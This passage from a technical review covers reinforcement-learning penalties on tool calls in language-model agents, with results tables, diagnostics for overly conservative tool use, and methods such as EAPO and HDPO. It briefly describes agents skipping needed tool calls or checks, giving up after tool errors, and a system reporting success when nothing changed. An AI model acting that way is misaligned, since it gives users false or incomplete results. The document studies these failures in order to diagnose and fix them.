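| Penalty after the first stage | 45.8% | 1.13 |

This result supports the claim about timing. A penalty that worked well when introduced later in training left the model 4.9 points less accurate when applied from the start. The correctness gate did not prevent this drop, possibly because the model learned to avoid searching in all-correct groups and then did the same on harder questions.

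The model trained with the early penalty kept searching. In the same tests, Search-R1, which has no search penalty, scored 41.2% with 1.47 searches per question. The early-penalty model was about as accurate with a third fewer searches, but it did not improve on Search-R1's accuracy as the delayed-penalty model did. It made 0.18 fewer searches per question than the delayed-penalty model, which could explain its lower accuracy only if more than a quarter of those missing searches would have corrected an answer. That is possible, but the model may also have learned to search less skillfully.

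A single comparison on a 3-billion-parameter model leaves much doubt, and differences between training runs could account for part of the gap. Starting the penalty immediately also applies it for a larger share of training, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of penalizing early from the effect of penalizing for longer. A fairer test would use the same number of penalized steps for both versions.

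The delayed penalty took effect all at once rather than ramping up. Searches fell from about 2.0 per question to below 1.0, while answer quality dipped slightly and then held steady. This result supports delaying the penalty but gives no reason to think a linear ramp would have worked better.

Chen and colleagues offer weaker evidence on the same point. In one version of AKBE, they chose all the targets in advance, using a model that had already completed GRPO training. That model could answer questions without tools that the model in training could not yet answer, so the targets discouraged calls too soon. With these fixed targets, Qwen3-4B made slightly fewer calls, and its accuracy on questions that require combining facts was 45.8%, compared with 46.8% when the targets came from the model in training. Chen and colleagues call this premature tool suppression, but the fixed targets also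 came from a different version of the model, which could have made them less useful for other reasons. Accuracy also still slightly exceeded that of plain GRPO.

Srinivasan, by contrast, applied every penalty from the first step to an untrained network, yet at λ = 0.2 or below the agent still learned to make nearly all the worthwhile calls on medium and hard tasks. This is probably because its tools worked properly from the beginning. The agent had to learn which tool suited a task, but not how to write a good query or interpret a page of results.

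### Early penalties that helped

An early penalty can even increase exploration, depending on what the model must do to avoid it. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with PPO on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent performs household tasks. They penalized any step that returned exactly the same observation as an earlier step in the same attempt. The penalty for each repeat was 1/40 of the reward for success, and actions that led to new information were not penalized.

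Two agents trained for 100 steps each, one with the penalty and one without it, using the same random seed and otherwise identical settings. Both were tested in rooms like those in training and in unfamiliar ones.

| | No penalty | Penalty of 1/40 |
|---|---|---|
| Success in familiar rooms | 39.1% | 57.8% |
| Success in unfamiliar rooms | 34.4% | 52.3% |
| Repeated observations, familiar rooms | 59.3% | 37.0% |
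| Different locations visited, familiar rooms | 4.68 | 6.17 |

The penalized agent explored more before it became more successful. Around training step 50, it saw about 22 different observations per attempt, compared with 15 for the other agent, while both succeeded about 21% of the time. By step 100, the penalized agent was ahead on training tasks too.

The total penalty was large at first. Around training step 25, the penalized agent's attempts lasted about 47 steps, and 63% of its observations were repeats. The roughly 30 penalties per attempt added up to three-quarters of the reward for success, and the agent succeeded only 11% of the time. But it could not avoid the penalty by doing nothing. An attempt continued until it succeeded or reached 50 steps, and every invalid action returned the same message, "Nothing happens," so each invalid action after the first was penalized. The agent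 had to find something new to do to avoid further penalties.

A penalty on every tool call has no such safeguard, because a model can usually avoid it by answering from memory. The result is a reason to penalize wasted calls more readily than calls in general. Dupty and colleagues also found that the penalty's strength mattered, since 1/10 destabilized training and 1/100 had no visible benefit. With 30 repeats, a penalty of 1/10 would total three times the reward for success. The main comparison used one run per setting, but the large gap and the similar results in unfamiliar rooms make it fairly convincing.

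Penalizing only calls beyond a budget can also help. When Abdelaziz and colleagues removed that penalty from their reward, scores fell by about 9 points in aggregate across three tests. Without the penalty, the reward's partial credit encourages extra calls.

*Learning When to Plan* (2025) penalized agents for each token they wrote in plans. Penalties of 0.001 and 0.005 per token both made the agents plan less often and more briefly, but their scores barely changed. The paper suggests that agents learn to do much of the planning without writing it down. This result is a poor guide to search penalties, because a model can't internalize a fact it has never seen.

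### A penalty for not searching

*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to train Search-R1, used penalties to encourage searching. It gave Qwen2.5 models a reward called F1, which here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the known answer. Training collapsed because the models increasingly gave no answer, though their accuracy on the questions they did answer stayed fairly steady. A missing answer and a completely wrong one both earned zero, so the reward did little to encourage answering.

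Xu and colleagues then subtracted 0.1 from the reward if the model made no search and another 0.1 if it gave no answer. This stopped the collapse, and average accuracy rose from 39.1% to 42.9% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 28.8% to 32.1% for the 3-billion-parameter one. They introduced both penalties at once, so the separate effect of the search penalty is unknown. The penalty for not answering probably had the larger effect, because missing answers caused the collapse.

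These are the opposite of tool-call penalties, so the improvement is not evidence that penalizing calls is safe. A penalty for not searching would also encourage needless searches on questions the model could answer from memory. But like the fading bonus, it might help early in training if tool calls are disappearing.

The same study shows how easily a trainer could mistake the effect of another change for that of a penalty. With a reward only for exactly correct answers, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 1.97 searches when trained with PPO, 1.44 with GRPO and 1.35 with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm. REINFORCE was also the most accurate of the three, at 43.7%. Switching from PPO to REINFORCE therefore cut searches by almost a third without any penalty on them. GRPO was the least stable, and *ParaVT* lost its tool calls with no penalty in place, so a trainer whose penalized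 GRPO run collapses needs to compare it with an unpenalized run before blaming the penalty.

### Applying the results to larger agents

Most of these experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters and a single search tool. *ASTRA* used larger models and more tools, but it tested how to balance a reward, not when to start a penalty. None of the experiments trained a flagship commercial model of 2026.

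Values of λ are unlikely to carry over to other settings. At λ = 0.05, an agent that makes 50 calls to fix a program would lose 2.5 in reward, more than it could earn by succeeding. The relation between the penalty for a call and its benefit is more likely to hold at any scale, because it follows from the reward. The tendency for strong penalties to hurt most on tasks that need several calls, which appeared both in a tiny network and in language models, is also more likely to hold.

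Timing probably matters less when the model already uses its tools well. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* compared different rewards and training set-ups for its two crop-and-zoom models. The changes strongly affected tool use in Qwen2.5-VL, which had little skill with the tool at first, but had much less effect on Qwen3-VL, which was already familiar with it. A capable model may therefore need little or no delay before a mild penalty begins.

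A penalty can still suppress tool use in a large or newer model. Ye and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter model, for example, almost stopped using tools under OTC-PO. An experienced agent may also have little experience with a particular tool, such as a company's internal database with its own query language. Its first calls to that tool may fail often enough that an immediate penalty discourages further attempts. A trainer can check for this by measuring the gain from that tool separately, since an average over all tools could hide the problem.

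## Recognising overly conservative tool use and finding its cause

A model's call count can fall because it has dropped needless calls or because it has stopped making useful ones, and averages often can't show which. Suppose a model can answer 800 of 1,000 test questions without tools, but not the other 200. A trainer then trains it further in two separate runs, each with a different penalty, to produce models A and B.

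| | Before the penalty | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls per question, answerable alone | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Calls per question, tools needed | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Accuracy, answerable alone | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Accuracy, tools needed | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Calls per question, overall | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Accuracy, overall | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Both penalties cut calls by 40% and leave overall accuracy unchanged. In Model A, the penalty removed only unnecessary calls. Model B answers 40 fewer questions correctly among those that need tools. It answers 40 more correctly among those that don't, perhaps because its transcripts are less cluttered. If half of the questions from real users need tools, Model A will score 75% and Model B 67.5%.

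### Sorting the questions

To tell these cases apart, the trainer runs each held-out question several times with tools disabled, then separates the questions the model answers correctly at least once from those it never answers correctly. Eight attempts per question is a reasonable minimum. If the model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, it still has a 17% chance of failing all eight attempts, compared with 3% for 16 attempts.

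Multiple-choice questions need a stricter rule, because eight random guesses at a four-option question include at least one correct answer 90% of the time. Requiring six correct answers out of eight lowers the chance of passing by guessing to below 1%.

Disabling a tool should include removing its description from the prompt. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* studied models that crop and zoom into images. Blocking the tool but leaving its description in place reduced average accuracy from 48.4% to 42.6% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 53.0% to 40.0% for Qwen3-VL. A trainer who tested this way would wrongly conclude that many questions need the tool.

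The trainer then tracks the call rate and accuracy in each set throughout training. If the trainer sorts the questions only once, calls may fall in the "tools needed" set because the model has learned to answer some of those questions alone. If the trainer sorts them again at each checkpoint, that set shrinks to the hardest questions, and accuracy there can fall without any loss of skill. The most informative questions are those that the model could not answer alone at the start and still can't. If both calls and accuracy fall on these, the model is probably avoiding useful calls.

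Forcing a tool call can show how many questions the model got wrong because it skipped the tool. For each question where the model made no call and answered wrongly, the trainer starts the response with the opening of a tool call and lets the model continue. The trainer also reruns the same questions without forcing a call, because the model will get some right on a second attempt anyway. If the model answers 30 of 100 such questions correctly with a forced call and 5 without one, skipping the tool accounts for about 25 of the wrong answers.

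The forced call may also fail because the model has become worse at using the tool. Repeating the test on a checkpoint saved before the penalty began can reveal this. If the old checkpoint gets 30 right and the current model gets 10, the model has lost skill at using the tool as well as the habit of calling it.

### What a user would notice

Users don't see how often a model calls its tools, but they may see it answer from memory or guess when it should have looked something up. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, a model rewarded only for correct answers often guessed from the original image, and sometimes zoomed in once without materially changing its answer. Such superficial calls keep the call count above zero, which makes tool avoidance harder to spot.

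The crop-and-zoom study gives a rough count of missed calls. It trained Qwen2.5-VL without a penalty and found 370 questions that the model failed without tools, both before and after training, and still failed with the zoom tool available. In 271 of these, the model never used the zoom tool. Two authors inspected a random 100 of the 271 and judged that the model should have used it on 82 of them.

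That suggests about 220 missed calls, though most of them probably would not have led to a correct answer. When the trained model zoomed on questions it could not answer without the tool, it got only about 13% right. At that rate, forcing a call would have corrected about 30 of the 220.

Skipped checks are harder for a user to notice. In Li and Shi's file-permission task, the untrained model never read the access-control file, and the system reported success although nothing had changed. No penalty caused this, and the case for expecting penalties to cause skipped checks is theoretical. An outcome reward gives no credit for checking an answer that was already right, so with a penalty, each such check only lowers the reward.

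Agents may also stop searching too early. Chroma's agent did this when it received no credit for the documents it found, and *ASTRA*'s agents did it when they were rewarded only for precision.

Some agents give up when a tool fails temporarily. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) examined 808 cases in which one trained model failed to recover from such an error. In 53% of them, the model made another call but got it wrong, usually by repeating the same call with a small change. In the other 47%, it made no further call, and often told the user that the tool seemed to have failed and that they should try again later. Training under more varied conditions reduced these abandoned attempts from 380 to about 240. These results don't involve a tool-call penalty, so an agent that gives up easily may just need more practice with errors.

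### When calls disappear without a penalty

In *ParaVT*, Qwen3-VL answered questions about long videos by cropping out short sections to inspect more closely. In an early run, the model stopped making tool calls within seven steps, but its average accuracy on six tests barely changed, from 59.7% to 59.9%.

The likely reason is that cropping often earned no extra reward, because the model also received up to 64 frames from across the whole video and could often answer from those alone. Yang and colleagues therefore varied the number of frames between 4 and 64, so that some questions were hard to answer without cropping.

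This change alone raised the average to 1.36 crops per rollout, but accuracy was slightly lower, at 59.4%. Combining it with rewards for valid calls and correct formatting gave 60.9% accuracy with only 0.21 crops per rollout. Bringing back tool calls therefore did not improve accuracy by itself.

The training count was also a poor guide to the finished model's behaviour. The model averaged 0.21 crops in training but used the tool on at least 99.6% of questions in every test for which the paper lists tool use. During training, it sampled its tokens at random, which often produced malformed responses, including calls with the wrong tag. In testing, it always picked the most likely token. Trainers should therefore count calls under the settings that users will get.

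A model can also learn to stop calling a tool because the tool is useless. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with several search engines over the same collection of Wikipedia text, including one that returned random passages.

| Search engine | Change in searching during training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random passages | Soon avoided searching | 24.1% |
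| Keyword matching (BM25) | Searched more and more | 35.2% |
| Matching by meaning (E5, exact) | Made a moderate number of searches | 43.0% |

Avoiding the random engine was sensible because its results could not help. With the mediocre keyword engine, the model apparently searched more to compensate for weak results. The call count alone is therefore a poor measure of a tool's quality, and a trainer should read a sample of the tool's results before changing the penalty. If a search engine is broken during training, the harm could persist after it is repaired, because a model that has stopped searching won't receive the improved results.

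The same study shows how a model can fail to start calling tools. A version of Qwen-7B trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had trouble writing search requests in the required format, so few early rollouts contained a successful search. With PPO it learned slowly and scored 34.4%, compared with 43.4% for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. With GRPO its training collapsed and it scored 10.0%, compared with 42.0% for Qwen2.5-7B.

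Training without a penalty doesn't always reduce calls. In the mathematics runs by Zeng and colleagues, they tripled.

### Efficiency or avoidance

In *OpenThinkIMG*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL model to answer questions about charts using tools that read text, mark points and draw lines. Training did not penalise tool calls, but the average number of calls per question fell from about 0.63 to between 0.10 and 0.12 after 250 to 300 steps. Su and colleagues interpret this as efficiency, with the model learning to use tools mainly when they helped.

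The accuracy results partly support this. The trained model scored 59.4%, compared with 45.7% after the cold start and 51.6% for a version trained with reinforcement learning but without feedback from the visual tools. But at 0.12 calls per question, the model used a tool on at most 12% of questions. To account for the full 7.8-point lead over the version without visual feedback, tool calls would have to correct a wrong answer on about two-thirds of those questions. That is possible, but some of the lead probably came from elsewhere. Testing the finished model with its tools disabled would show how much it still relied on them.

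*Diversity Over Frequency* reports more of the comparisons needed to interpret a falling curve. Its model answered questions about the positions of objects in images.

| Training | Rollouts with a call at the end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tools banned throughout | 0% | 58.1% |
| Correct answers only | about 2% | 59.2% |
| Bonus for correct answers that used a tool | 100% | 59.9% |
| Added incentive for varied responses | about 3% | 62.9% |
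| Varied responses, tools banned | 0% | 57.8% |

Rewarding tool use raised accuracy by only 0.7 points, which suggests that the abandoned calls were not very useful. The most accurate model also rarely used its tool by the end of training. This looks more like efficiency than avoidance, although the incentive for varied responses raised accuracy only when the model had access to the tool during training.

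The bonus is an imperfect test because it can encourage poor calls. The model trained with it made about three times as many crops as the one trained on correct answers only, but the crops overlapped just as much, so they mostly covered the same places. The table also gives only overall accuracy, which could hide losses on a few questions that needed a closer look. The case for efficiency would be stronger if calls decreased mainly on questions the model can answer without the tool, accuracy held on the rest, and forcing calls corrected few of the model's wrong answers.

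### Fewer calls or worse calls

When accuracy falls on questions that need tools, the model may be calling too rarely or using the tool badly. The crop-and-zoom study separates these by including the call rate in the first part of the earlier formula for the gain from a call. The result is the call gain:

call gain = share wrong without tools × call rate on those questions × share correct after a call

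The second factor is the call policy, and the third is the call quality. Model B from the opening example gets 80 of its 200 tool-dependent questions right, down from 120. If it previously used a tool on all 200, the call gain was 0.2 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.12. The gain could have fallen to 0.08 because the model now uses a tool on only two-thirds of those questions, or because it still uses one on all of them but succeeds only 40% of the time. Forcing the model to call the tool should recover most of the lost answers in the first case but not in the second.

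On tasks that require several calls, this formula counts stopping after the first search as poor call quality, because the model did make a call. The trainer should therefore also force a second or third search on questions where the model stopped early.

The full calculation subtracts spoiled answers, as before, and also accounts for answers that change when the model sees the tool's description but doesn't call it. The next table gives the main results for the study's two models, both trained without a penalty.

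| | Qwen2.5-VL, start → end | Qwen3-VL, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without tools | 48.4% → 63.4% | 53.0% → 69.3% |
| Accuracy with tools | 41.9% → 65.4% | 61.2% → 74.2% |
| Correct after a call, if wrong without tools | 9.7% → 13.2% | 41.1% → 36.6% |
| Wrong after a call, if right without tools | 39.8% → 4.4% | 15.7% → 6.8% |

For Qwen3-VL, the benefit of having the tool shrank from 8.3 points to 4.9, while the share of questions the model could not answer alone fell from 47% to 31%. The tool therefore had fewer errors left to correct, so the smaller benefit does not necessarily mean the model got worse at using it. The remaining questions were also harder, which may explain the small drop in call quality.

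Knowing the cause helps in choosing a remedy. Another version of the training added a bonus of 0.1 to the reward for correct answers that used the tool. Qwen2.5-VL then zoomed more often on every kind of question, which corrected more failures but also spoiled more answers that it would have got right without the tool. Its success rate per call on questions it could not answer alone improved only modestly. A bonus can therefore restore the call rate without much improving the quality of the calls.

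Inspecting failed calls can show what the model needs to learn. In 99 of the 370 persistent failures, the model had zoomed in. It chose the wrong region in 52 of these. In another 37 it found the right region but still gave a wrong answer, although the authors could see the evidence in the crop. The other 10 remained too hard to read even after zooming. Examples of accurate cropping would address only the first problem.

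### When the call format breaks

Valid calls can also disappear because the model starts writing them incorrectly. Tool-using models write control tokens to mark where a call begins and where their turn ends. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning can make some of these tokens far too likely.

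In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained with GRPO on tasks that require several tool calls. At first the model produced well-formed calls and ordinary text replies. Then stray control tokens appeared in its replies, and eventually most of its outputs contained only a marker that opens a call followed by one that ends the turn. Its score fell from 3.5% to zero. A log that counts only valid calls would show a drop in calls here, just as it would if the model had learned to avoid tools.

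To check whether the model had lost its ability to use tools, Hao and colleagues gave it a different set of tool tasks in two call formats. In the format used for training, it scored zero, down from 31.6% before training. In the other format, it scored 24.75%, close to the original model's 26.0%. Much of its ability had evidently survived, but both models scored zero on the multi-turn tasks in the second format, so this evidence covers only simpler tool use.

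Supervised training before reinforcement learning prevented the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but Qwen3-1.7B still fell to zero. Alternating the two methods worked better. After some rounds of reinforcement learning, the trainers gave each model correct solutions to learn from, for questions it had failed in every rollout. This raised the score to 20.0% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 12.5% to 23.25% for Qwen3-1.7B.

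The drawback is that the model can become too dependent on one format. After the alternating training, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored only 8.75% in the unfamiliar format. Including several call formats in the supervised examples might reduce this problem, but Hao and colleagues didn't test that.

### Matching symptoms to remedies

Several causes can act at once, so the trainer should first rule out faulty tools and malformed calls, which are quick to check. The remedies in the table are based on both the experimental results and reasoning about penalties, and some have no direct experimental support.

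| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls and accuracy fall on questions that need tools, and forced calls recover many answers | Penalty too strong | Calls persist in a matching run with λ = 0 | Lower λ and add a correctness gate |
| Calls disappear soon after the penalty begins, while the model still uses tools poorly | Penalty too early | A run with a later penalty keeps its calls | Return to a saved copy and delay the penalty |
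| Calls disappear without a penalty, but accuracy holds | Training questions rarely need the tool | Accuracy is similar with tools disabled | Accept it if users' questions are similar, otherwise add questions that need the tool |
| The model stops calling a particular tool | Broken or uninformative tool | Its results rarely contain useful information | Repair the tool before resuming training |
| Few valid calls from the start | Model does not know the call format | Many attempted calls are malformed | Cold start |
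| The model still calls tools, but gets more tool-dependent questions wrong | Poor call quality, or stopping too early | Inspect failed calls and force further ones | Train on good examples, or reward further useful steps |
| The model gives up after a tool error | Too little practice with failures | Introduce temporary errors in a test | Include such errors in training |
| Outputs become empty or fill with stray markers | Control-token collapse | Read raw outputs and try another call format | Return to a saved copy and alternate supervised training with reinforcement learning |

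## Penalising only the calls a question did not need

Lowering λ or delaying the penalty still penalizes every call equally, whether or not the question needed it. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 instead estimate during training whether calls were needed, and mainly penalize the ones that seem to have added nothing.

### Attempts with and without tools

EAPO (efficient agentic policy optimization), the method in *Learning When Not to Act*, generates 16 rollouts per question. In at least two of them, the prompt forbids tools and the training program blocks any call. EAPO uses these tool-free rollouts to set the penalty, whereas AKBE uses such rollouts to choose examples for imitation.

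Without such attempts, unnecessary calls can go undetected. If all 16 rollouts on a simple sum use Python once, comparing them cannot show whether the call was needed, because there is no rollout without Python to compare against.

EAPO calculates the reward from the number of calls in the rollout, c, and the fewest calls in any correct rollout on the same question, c_min:

factor = exp(−β(c − c_min))

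reward = R × (d + (1 − d) × factor)

Here d is the question's difficulty, measured as the share of its rollouts that were wrong, and β, which is 1 in the main experiments, sets the strength of the penalty. R is 1 or 0 in mathematics and a word-overlap score on factual questions, so a completely wrong answer earns 0 however many calls the rollout made.

Suppose 14 of the 16 rollouts are correct on an easy question (d = 0.125) and only 2 are correct on a hard one (d = 0.875). A correct answer then earns the following.

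| Calls beyond c_min | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.88 |

If a tool-free attempt succeeds on the easy question, c_min is 0 and every call counts as extra. If the successful attempt with the fewest calls on the hard question used three searches, those three incur no penalty.

The advantages also differ between the two questions. Suppose seven correct rollouts on the easy question answered directly and seven made one call. The direct answers get an advantage of +1.04 and the correct answers with one call get −0.53, so the update discourages the call even though the answer was right. On the hard question, correct rollouts with three and five calls get +2.81 and +2.47, so the update strongly reinforces both.

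### A warm-up without a schedule

At β = 1, the penalty for a correct rollout's first extra call is 0.63 times the share of rollouts that were correct. Wrong answers are not penalised, so if nearly every rollout makes one extra call, the average penalty is about 0.63 times the square of that share. This is 0.006 when the model is right 10% of the time, 0.16 at 50% and 0.51 at 90%. Under an ordinary correctness gate, the average penalty grows only in proportion to accuracy.

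EAPO therefore has a built-in warm-up for each question. A linear warm-up eventually applies λ_max to every question, but EAPO keeps the penalty low on any question the model has not mastered.

Performance was similar across values of β for roughly the first 25 steps. The paper attributes this to the difficulty term, which is plausible, but the models also had little time to diverge, and no run removed the difficulty term alone. Later in training, a moderate β gave the best accuracy and a large β reduced it. With β = 0, the model made more calls without being more accurate.

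The built-in warm-up follows accuracy, which can be high before the model has learned to use its tools. For example, a model might answer a question correctly 60% of the time alone and 95% of the time with one search. If half the rollouts search, about 78% are correct, and a correct answer after a search receives a reward of 0.51. The average reward is then 0.48 for searching and 0.60 for answering directly, so EAPO discourages a search that raises accuracy by 35 percentage points. At β = 0.1, the average reward for searching would be 0.88, which suggests using a much smaller β when there are many questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time without searching.

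The multiplier also shrinks the penalty for malformed output, R = −1, as calls increase. On the easy question above, a malformed rollout with three extra calls receives −0.17 instead of −1. A simple fix is to apply the multiplier only to positive rewards.

In its discussion of earlier work, the paper warns that strong penalties early in training may lead a model to avoid tools, but none of its runs test this. The baselines include no fixed or scheduled penalty, and they also leave out OTC-PO, the method the warning concerns.

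### What EAPO saved

The table compares ordinary GRPO with EAPO on five sets of mathematics problems and four of factual questions.

| Model | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: calls | Factual: F1 | Factual: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 51.7 → 55.0 | 1.13 → 0.97 | 36.3 → 42.9 | 2.54 → 2.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.2 → 63.5 | 0.96 → 0.99 | 46.8 → 51.6 | 2.87 → 2.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.3 → 55.1 | 1.11 → 0.99 | 48.7 → 52.2 | 3.04 → 2.11 |

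The paper's headline gains of 7% to 10% are relative. The absolute gains are 3.9 to 4.8 points across the nine sets, which is still a good result given that the number of calls also fell.

The savings came mostly from fewer searches. On grade-school word problems, the 7-billion-parameter model still averaged 1.01 calls per problem after EAPO, although the original model could solve 90.2% of them without tools. EAPO is meant to remove such unnecessary calls. They may have persisted because the prompt for the tool-free attempts forbade tools, which could have taught the model to work without them only when told to.

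The next table shows what happened when the researchers removed parts of EAPO from the Qwen2.5-7B run, with plain GRPO for comparison.

| Training | HotpotQA: F1 | HotpotQA: calls | MATH: accuracy | MATH: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full EAPO | 54.1 | 1.99 | 90.0 | 1.03 |
| No tool term in the reward | 51.2 | 3.49 | 87.6 | 1.06 |
| No token reweighting | 51.4 | 1.48 | 86.6 | 0.99 |
| No cold start | 32.7 | 2.03 | 75.4 | 1.12 |
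| Plain GRPO | 54.4 | 2.62 | 86.0 | 0.97 |

The tool term cut searches on HotpotQA by 43% and raised F1 by 2.9 points. Token reweighting, which is separate from the tool-call penalty, strengthens the update on tokens the model was unsure of in correct rollouts and on tokens it was confident about in wrong ones. Without reweighting, the model searched least and scored three points below plain GRPO on HotpotQA, so the penalty may still have been too strong for questions that combine facts. The paper did not test removing only the tool-free rollouts, so their contribution is unknown.

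### The cheapest success as the standard

A trainer can estimate how many calls a question needs from the correct attempt that used the fewest, without running tool-free rollouts. *LightSearcher* does this with the running record of minimum call counts described earlier. Half of the reward comes from the answer and half from the tool term, so one excess call reduces a perfect score from 1 to 0.74.

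Used alone, this penalty made the model overly conservative. On HotpotQA, plain GRPO reached an F1 of 51.3 with 2.16 searches per question. Adding only the tool term lowered F1 to 49.3 and searches to 1.03 per question.

LightSearcher's remedy is written advice. Every five training steps, a language model compares good and bad attempts and writes guidelines, which go into the prompt with a successful example. Early guidelines covered basics such as the response format, and later ones recommended using as few calls as possible. Trained with both the advice and the penalty, the model scored 54.1 with 1.62 searches, and it no longer needed the advice after training. With the advice alone, it scored 54.5 with 2.06 searches. The penalty reduced searches by about a fifth and lowered the score by 0.4 points, while the advice accounts for the gain in accuracy.

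The finished model may still stop too soon on hard questions. On MuSiQue, whose questions chain two to four facts, it averaged 1.34 searches when right and 1.26 when wrong. *LightSearcher* interprets this as cutting back on excessive searching. But ReSearch made more than two searches per question on the same dataset and was slightly more accurate, so some of the searches the finished model skipped were probably useful.

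For longer tasks, it makes sense to measure excess as a proportion. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimSearcher*, multiply the reward for a correct answer by

2e^(−δ) / (1 + e^(−δ)), where δ = (c − c_min) / c_min

and c_min comes from the current group. Doubling the minimum number of calls reduces the reward to 0.54, whether the model made 2 calls instead of 1 or 40 instead of 20. One extra call on top of 20 costs only 2.5%. This suits research agents much better than a fixed charge per call. A second multiplier of the same form penalizes long outputs.

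They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, to research questions on the web. They first gave it supervised training on economical examples, then compared three rewards. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions, and BrowseComp requires persistent web browsing.

| Reward | GAIA: accuracy, calls | BrowseComp: accuracy, calls | Humanity's Last Exam: accuracy, calls |
|---|---|---|---|
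| Correctness only | 64.1%, 25.4 | 33.9%, 74.1 | 28.3%, 31.1 |
| Correctness and efficiency | 69.9%, 20.1 | 32.8%, 47.2 | 27.8%, 19.5 |
| Efficiency without the gate | 13.6%, 0.07 | 0.7%, 0.20 | 12.4%, 1.2 |

With the gate, the efficiency terms cut calls by 21% to 37%. Accuracy rose by almost six points on GAIA and fell by about one point or less on the other two benchmarks. This is some of the best evidence that a penalty can work on long tasks and on a model larger than those in most earlier experiments.

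Removing the gate nearly eliminated tool use, but it also removed the factor that rewards correct answers, so the run resembles *ASTRA*'s test of precision alone. It does not measure how much harm a small ungated penalty would do.

### Separate signals for accuracy and efficiency

*Act Wisely* (Yan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduced HDPO (hierarchical decoupled policy optimization), which calculates separate advantages for accuracy and efficiency. The accuracy advantage is the usual one. For the efficiency advantage, HDPO gives each correct rollout a score of 1 / (calls + 1) and compares it only with the scores of the other correct rollouts on that question. If fewer than two rollouts are correct, the efficiency advantage is zero. The update gives the accuracy advantage a weight of 1 and the efficiency advantage a weight of 0.15.

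This is close to the earlier suggestion of applying λ after dividing by the standard deviation, but with a constant weight. In a group with 2 correct rollouts out of 16, correctness contributes about +2.65 to each correct rollout, and efficiency adds 0.15 to the one with fewer tool calls and subtracts 0.15 from the other. When all the rollouts are correct, only the efficiency signal remains.

Yan and colleagues argue that a single combined reward is poorly suited to penalising only unneeded calls, because a strong penalty suppresses useful calls too and a weak one disappears when GRPO divides by the spread in accuracy. Their point about weak penalties holds only in groups that mix right and wrong answers, because the size of the penalty cancels out in all-correct groups.

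They also argue that an "implicit cognitive curriculum" makes a schedule unnecessary, because few groups contain two correct rollouts early in training. That phase may be short, since at a success rate of one in eight, 61% of groups of 16 contain at least two correct rollouts. They trained on questions that a model had answered correctly at least once in eight tries, so the efficiency signal was probably active from near the start.

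HDPO was used to train Metis, an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images using code and search. The table shows its accuracy at different efficiency weights.

| Weight | V* Bench | HRBench-8K | CharXiv reasoning | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain GRPO) | 88.7 | 79.2 | 51.0 | 76.9 |
| 0.10 | 88.0 | 81.0 | 52.7 | 77.4 |
| 0.15 | 91.1 | 82.0 | 54.1 | 78.0 |
| 0.20 | 87.4 | 80.5 | 51.5 | 77.2 |

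Accuracy peaks at a strength of 0.15, and most of the gain is gone at 0.20, so the strength still needs to be chosen carefully even when the signals are kept apart. The comparison does not include a combined penalty, which would have tested the main argument directly.

In the paper's headline example, tool use fell from 98% with plain GRPO to 2% with Metis. Tools used on only 2% of questions can account for at most two points of accuracy, so Metis must have become better at answering directly. Testing it with forced tool calls would show whether it now skips calls it needs.

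### What a lucky guess does

In all of these comparisons, a lucky guess can wrongly count as evidence that a question needs no tools. Suppose one rollout guesses correctly without a call, two succeed after 2 and 4 calls, and a fourth fails after 4 calls. The table gives the advantages under each method's published settings, leaving out format, length and token weighting.

| Method | Lucky guess | Right, 2 calls | Right, 4 calls | Wrong, 4 calls |
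|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| EAPO | +1.62 | −0.14 | −0.38 | −1.10 |
| LightSearcher | +1.31 | +0.22 | −0.03 | −1.50 |
| SlimSearcher | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| HDPO | +0.79 | +0.50 | +0.44 | −1.73 |

SlimSearcher fares worst because it divides by c_min. The formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, but when c_min = 0 the relative excess is still enormous. Every correct rollout with a call then gets almost no reward, so the update treats careful research like failure. Dividing by c_min + 1 would reduce the penalty. Correct guesses without a call should be rare on BrowseComp, but Xie and colleagues note that a model can answer many GAIA questions from memory.

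HDPO is the most robust here, since both researched answers keep clearly positive advantages. LightSearcher's penalties are mild, but a single correct guess permanently lowers its standard for how many calls a question needs. It makes 120 attempts at each question over ten passes through the data. If 30 of those are guesses, each with a 5% chance of being correct, there is a 79% chance that at least one succeeds.

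If the guess had been wrong, all four methods would have given both correct rollouts positive advantages. A trainer could therefore require two correct tool-free rollouts before treating a question as answerable without tools.

### Answering before searching

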